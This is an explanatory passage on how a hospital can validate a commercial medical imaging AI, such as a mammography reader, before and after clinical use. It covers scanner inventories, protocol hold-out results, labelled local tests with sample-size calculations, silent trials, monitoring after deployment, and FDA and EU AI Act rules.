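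To prove that, a tester has to change only the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. A tester can move a marker with image-editing software, but needs paired images or an accurate simulation to change a machine's noise or contrast realistically.

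## Testing a model at a new hospital before clinical use

A hospital that buys a commercial AI usually can't inspect the model's internal features or retrain it, but it can test the product on its own scans. Suppose a breast screening service examines 24,000 women a year, finds cancer in 8 of every 1,000, and wants an AI to read mammograms. The service can begin some tests before signing a contract, but others have to wait until each machine has imaged enough women with cancer.

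### Listing the machines

The service first counts how many women were imaged with each combination of machine and software, mostly using the image headers. It then asks the vendor which machines and software versions produced the training images, and which produced the images used to set the threshold.

| Machine | Women a year | In the vendor's training data? | Cancers in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
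| A | 12,000 | yes, with the same software | 288 |
| B, same model as A with newer software | 6,000 | only with the older software | 48 |
| C, from another manufacturer | 6,000 | no | 24 |

The last column counts only cancers imaged with the machine's current software, which A has had for three years, B for one year and C for six months. A vendor that lists only manufacturers would treat A and B as the same, but in Aberdeen a software update alone tripled an AI's recall rate.

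*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a plan for managing radiology AI throughout its use, recommends a local test set that covers the hospital's scanner models. It also recommends checking each incoming scan's settings and noise level against specified limits. The inventory helps set those limits. An MRI department would list every sequence with its timings, and could start with the sequences the AI relies on most.

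### Protocol hold-out results from the developer

Vendors often report an AI's performance on patients who weren't in its training data, but those patients may have been scanned on the same machines as the training patients. If a developer pools scans from ten hospitals and randomly picks a tenth of the patients for testing, nearly every protocol in the test set also appears in training. The score then measures performance on new patients scanned with protocols the model was trained on, and a shortcut based on the scanner works as well in the test as it did in training.

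A model can perform much worse at a new hospital than on new patients from the sources of its training data. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model on images from a Boston hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.85 on other patients from those two sources and 0.69 on images from Stanford.

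A protocol hold-out tests a model on scans from a protocol that the developer left out of training entirely. Training on many protocols is still a good idea, as long as the developer reserves at least one for the test.

In the most thorough version of this test, a developer trains one model on each protocol and tests every model on every protocol. Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *MosaicMRI* with joint and spine scans from one Siemens scanner. Their models reconstructed images from a fraction of the usual measurements, which allows shorter scans. They divided the scans into seven groups by sequence, and some of the sequences suppressed the signal from fat. Models trained on a single group often did poorly on others. Those trained on fat-suppressed scans transferred best to other fat-suppressed scans and typically did worse on the rest. A model trained on all seven groups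 had the best average performance.

As in the scanner experiment by Guo and colleagues, the useful comparison is between models tested on the same images. All the scans came from one machine, so the grid separates the effect of the sequence from that of the scanner, but it can't show what effect another manufacturer's machine would have. It also measures image quality, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would miss anything.

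The same team compared a network trained on all body parts with one trained only on knees. They measured quality in decibels, where a drop of 3 means the mean squared error has doubled.

| Test images | Trained on all body parts | Trained on knees only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans from the same machine | 38.09 | 37.95 |
| fastMRI, a public dataset from elsewhere | 35.89 | 33.13 |

The two networks' errors differ by about 3% on the familiar machine, but on the outside scans the knee-only network's error is almost twice the other's. A buyer who saw only the results from the familiar machine would think the two networks were equally good.

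Hold-outs are especially important when the output is a number that doctors might treat as a measurement. *Retrospective Macromolecular Pool Fraction Mapping from Conventional Clinical MRI* (van Lune, Fuderer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the share of hydrogen bound to large molecules in the brain from three routine scans, one of them T1-weighted. Myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, is rich in these molecules, so the share drops where multiple sclerosis has damaged the myelin. Hospitals had made the T1-weighted scans with one of two sequences, spoiled gradient echo or MPRAGE. The team trained one version of the network on both sequences and one on each sequence alone, then tested all three on the same 1,237 examinations. The table gives the average estimate in white matter, with an asterisk where the sequence was missing from training.

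| Training scans | Philips, gradient echo | Philips, MPRAGE | Siemens, MPRAGE | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sequences | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.177 | 2.65% |
| MPRAGE only | 0.126* | 0.182 | 0.183 | 19.71% |
| Gradient echo only | 0.177 | 0.146* | 0.148* | 11.06% |

Leaving gradient echo out of training lowered the white matter estimate for the same Philips patients from 0.186 to 0.126, or by 32%. The unfamiliar sequence made ordinary white matter look almost as damaged as a demyelinating lesion, which measured 36% lower than normal-looking white matter in the version trained on both sequences. It also put white matter below grey matter (0.141), when the true value is higher in white matter.

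The two restricted versions had about half as many training scans, but each gave stable values on the sequence it was trained on, so having less data is unlikely to be the cause. The manufacturer mattered much less than the sequence. The version trained only on Philips gradient-echo scans was wrong by nearly the same amount on Philips and Siemens MPRAGE scans. A test that excluded Siemens scans from training but kept both sequences might not have revealed the problem.

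A test that checked only grey matter would have missed the failure, because the restricted versions varied less between groups there (3.83% and 1.77%) than the version trained on both sequences (5.63%). None of these figures measures accuracy directly, because the patients had no reference scans.

Giving the network each scan's timings and other settings as an extra input reduced the variation between familiar groups from 10.27% to 2.65% but did not prevent the errors on unfamiliar sequences. Van Lune and colleagues advise against using the network on a new sequence type without retraining or dedicated validation.

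Testing on images from elsewhere can also change which model looks best. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five networks on digitised American film mammograms and tested them on images from China, India and the UK. Every network's AUC fell by 0.165 to 0.320. At 95% specificity, sensitivity fell from 31–47% to 11–22%. ResNet-50, a standard network, had the highest AUC on the American images (0.867), but two networks pretrained on mammograms beat it on the Indian images, and one of them also beat it on the Chinese images. Differences between machines may not explain all of the drops, because the women also differed between countries and the UK images were digitised film, like the training images.

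For machine C, the service should ask the vendor how well the AI performed on each manufacturer's images when that manufacturer was left out of training. Even good results leave some doubt. Four manufacturers give only four results, and if the AUC fell by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15, the drop on a fifth would be hard to predict. The vendor will also probably retrain on all its images before selling the product, so the hospital would be buying a model similar to the ones tested, but not identical.

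### Estimates without local diagnoses

The service has thousands of images from machine C but only 24 cancers, so a method that needs no diagnoses would be attractive. One approach measures how far the new images are from the familiar ones. The vendor runs the AI on both sets, records its internal features, and calculates the distance between the average features of each set. If the vendor has done this for several machines on which it knows the AI's accuracy, it can plot accuracy against distance and use the plot to predict the AI's accuracy on machine C.

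The choice of distance affects the result. If a feature has the values 0 and 2 on the old machine and 1 and 1 on the new one, the distance between the averages is 0. The transport distance, which is the average distance the old values must move to match the new ones, is 1. Neither distance accounts for the weight the AI gives each feature. A different group of women would increase the distance too. A curve through three or four machines is a weak basis for predicting the next one.

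Another approach estimates accuracy from the AI's confidence. The vendor chooses a confidence cut-off so that the share of familiar cases above it equals the AI's accuracy on those cases. If accuracy is 90% and 90% of cases have a confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 75% of cases on machine C exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. This works only if confidence falls when accuracy does, and in the fruit phantom experiments it often didn't. The method also suits screening poorly, because cancer is so rare that missed cases barely affect overall accuracy.

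Ong Ly and colleagues estimate a model's AUC at other hospitals without using any outside images. They train a second copy of the model on images whose pixels they have shuffled at random. Shuffling destroys all anatomy and keeps only the mix of bright and dark pixels. If the second copy still predicts the disease, they assume that it is using traces of how the images were made, and subtract its advantage over guessing:

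estimated outside AUC = AUC on normal images − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

The table shows five of their 11 tests. (Some estimates differ by 0.01 from the formula because of rounding.)

| Training data | Outside data | AUC at home | AUC after shuffling | Estimate | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
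| COVID-19 X-rays, public | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT, diagnostic | Lung CT, radiotherapy planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | another hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

A model detected interstitial lung disease with an AUC of 0.85 from CT images in which no lung was visible.

Ong Ly and colleagues report that their estimates come within 4 points of the actual AUC on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. The average absolute error over the 11 tests is nearly 5 points, and the largest is 18, for the heart tracings. On the eight tests with X-rays or CT, the average absolute error is under 4 points, compared with 14 if one assumes that the AUC will be the same as at home. In three of the 11 tests, however, the estimate was no closer to the actual AUC than the AUC at home was.

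The method's main weakness for a buyer is that it gives the same answer for every hospital, so it can't be used to predict whether machine C will be worse than machine A. It also depends on the assumption that the mix of bright and dark pixels contains no useful sign of disease, although fluid in the lungs makes an X-ray brighter. Shuffling destroys sharpness and fine texture, so the method can miss a shortcut based on a manufacturer's edge enhancement. The study did not test it on MRI or mammograms. Only the vendor can use it, because it requires training a second model.

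These estimates are most useful for deciding what to test first. A poor estimate for machine C is a reason to collect its cancer cases before those from the other machines. Simulating a planned change of settings can help in the same way. The labelled test is still necessary even when the estimate is good.

### The labelled local test

The service now runs the AI on archived mammograms with known outcomes and counts the results separately for each machine. An overall figure can hide a dangerous failure, as in these invented results.

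| Machine | Cancers | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 288 | 259 | 90% |
| B | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| C | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All | 360 | 312 | 87% |

The overall sensitivity of 87% looks fine because most of the cancers come from machine A. On machine C, the AI misses half.

The number of cancers needed depends on the expected sensitivity p and the acceptable margin of error m. For a 95% confidence interval, it is approximately

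n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

In Aberdeen, the first human reader's sensitivity was about 0.86. To measure a sensitivity near that value to within 5 percentage points, the service needs

1.96² × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 185 cancers

This agrees with Kelly and colleagues' estimate that each subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. Fewer are needed when the AI has higher sensitivity. The AI they tested flagged 91.3% of screen-detected cancers, and at that sensitivity 122 would be enough.

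They also say that 10,000 to 15,000 examinations are needed, which seems too low. Screening found cancer in about 0.76% of the women in their past data, so it would take roughly 20,000 to 26,000 examinations to find 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. Their estimate fits better if the 150 to 200 also includes cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next round.

At a sensitivity of 0.86, the margin of error is 4 points for the 288 cancers from machine A, 10 for the 48 from B and 14 for the 24 from C. B and C each image about 48 women with cancer a year, so reaching 185 on either machine would take nearly four years. By then, the service may well have updated the software again. The most practical solution is to pool cases with other hospitals that have the same machine and software version, since four hospitals like this one could collect enough in a year.

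A small sample can still reveal a serious failure. With 12 of 24 cancers flagged on machine C, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 71%, well below 86%. The service doesn't need to wait four years to conclude that the AI is unsafe there at its present threshold. But if the AI had flagged all 24, it could still be missing about one cancer in eight. Comparing two machines takes more cases than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. With 185 cancers on each, the margin of error for the difference is 7 percentage points.

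The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because healthy women are plentiful. If specificity is about 90%, a sample of roughly 3,500 healthy women gives a margin of error of 1 percentage point, and machines B and C each image that many in about seven months. All sample sizes here are numbers of women, not images.

Two precautions keep the results from looking too good. The archive should include cancers found after a mammogram was read as clear, because otherwise the test leaves out cancers that the readers missed and the AI might miss too. The service also has to test any new threshold on different women from those used to set it, which further reduces the number of cancers available from B and C.

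### The silent trial

Next, the service runs a silent trial, in which the AI analyzes live examinations but clinicians don't see the output. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) identify the lack of local evidence of performance and safety as a major gap in medical AI. They also note that silent trials have other names, such as "shadow trial".

A silent trial can find problems that tests on archived data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50, no better than guessing. The infants' ages and the side of the affected kidney were distributed differently than before, and the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.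 The model could evidently still recognise the disease, but a hospital that had skipped the silent trial would have used it on patients before these problems were fixed.

For the screening service, the trial shows how many examinations fail to reach the AI, how many it can't process, and how many women it would recall on each machine. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) points out that live data include variation in how staff acquire images that past data may lack. It also calls for documented stress tests on difficult inputs, such as images with severe metal artefacts, before an AI influences care.

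Silent evaluations have no standard length. According to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent evaluations of models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. These models predict events that happen within days, whereas a cancer missed at screening may take years to appear.

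Machine B images about 1,000 women in two months. If the AI flags 8% of them, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a doubled recall rate. But only about eight of the women will have cancer. The hospital can therefore learn from two months of data whether the threshold gives a manageable number of recalls, but almost nothing about sensitivity. The London live run lasted eight weeks, and Kelly and colleagues would have preferred a longer one.

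Many published silent trials don't report checking the AI's outputs against the ground truth established in the same clinic, which is the most important comparison. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described this check, and the checks varied in thoroughness. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, but the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some.

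### Acting on the results

The service should write down its limits before it sees any results. For example, it might require the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80% on every machine. If a machine fails, the service can then use the AUC to help decide what to do about it.

| Result | Likely reason | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Usual AUC, but too many recalls or missed cancers on one machine | the scores have shifted | set a threshold for that machine and test it on other women |
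| Clearly lower AUC on one machine | the AI ranks its images badly | leave that machine's images to human readers |
| Clearly lower AUC on most machines, or on one that the AI has to cover | the training images were too narrow | ask the vendor to retrain, then repeat the tests |
| Too many errors at every threshold, even after retraining | the AI doesn't suit the service | reject it |

Machine C's sensitivity of 50% could belong in either of the first two rows. If the AI's AUC on machine C is 0.93, the same as on machine A, its scores are probably too low and a new threshold should help. If the AUC is 0.75, the drop of 0.18 is larger than the margin of error, which is about 0.11 with 24 cancers, so the AI is worse at ranking these images and the service should exclude the machine. An AUC of 0.87 would not settle which row applies, and excluding the machine is safer until more cases arrive.

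If radiologists will see the scores, the service also has to check that they are calibrated as probabilities. Gabbualoy and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.05 on their outside datasets. They conclude that safe use still requires recalibration with local diagnoses.

After approving a model, the hospital should retest it whenever there is a new machine, a software update or a change in image processing. It should also retest when it gets a new version of the AI or decides to use it on a different group, such as women with symptoms. For CT and MRI, changes in kernel, dose, slice thickness or sequence timing should also lead to a retest.

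The retest can start with a few hundred examinations, which will show whether the model's scores or the image features have shifted. If either has, the service repeats the labelled test for that machine. It should check both scores and features, because checking scores alone missed most of the simulated scanner changes in experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues.

A monthly chart of how many women the AI flags on each machine can reveal changes that nobody announced. If the AI normally flags 8% of the 500 women scanned on machine B each month, the count should usually be between 28 and 52. A software update like the one in Aberdeen would push it to about 120. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how AI performs after deployment, found few direct studies of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

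### US and EU rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a manufacturer's planned changes to its AI in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress created this route in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the possible effects on patients. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A manufacturer could add support for machine C this way if its plan covers new machines.

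US guidance on acquisition variation is more general. Ong Ly and colleagues cite principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators. Under these principles, training and test sets should not overlap, and developers should consider acquisition and site factors. The principles are not binding and include no minimum number of machines.

In the European Union, medical AI must meet the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical products. Their training and test data must take account of the setting where hospitals will use them, as far as the intended purpose requires. That plausibly covers local scanners, though the Act doesn't mention them. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications and don't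 require a new assessment. The Act as passed applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2, 2028, so a buyer can ask the vendor which date applies.

A change control plan covers the vendor's changes to the AI, but not software updates to the hospital's mammography machines. The service can use its contracts to require the machines' manufacturers to announce updates in advance and the AI vendor to supply raw scores for the retest.
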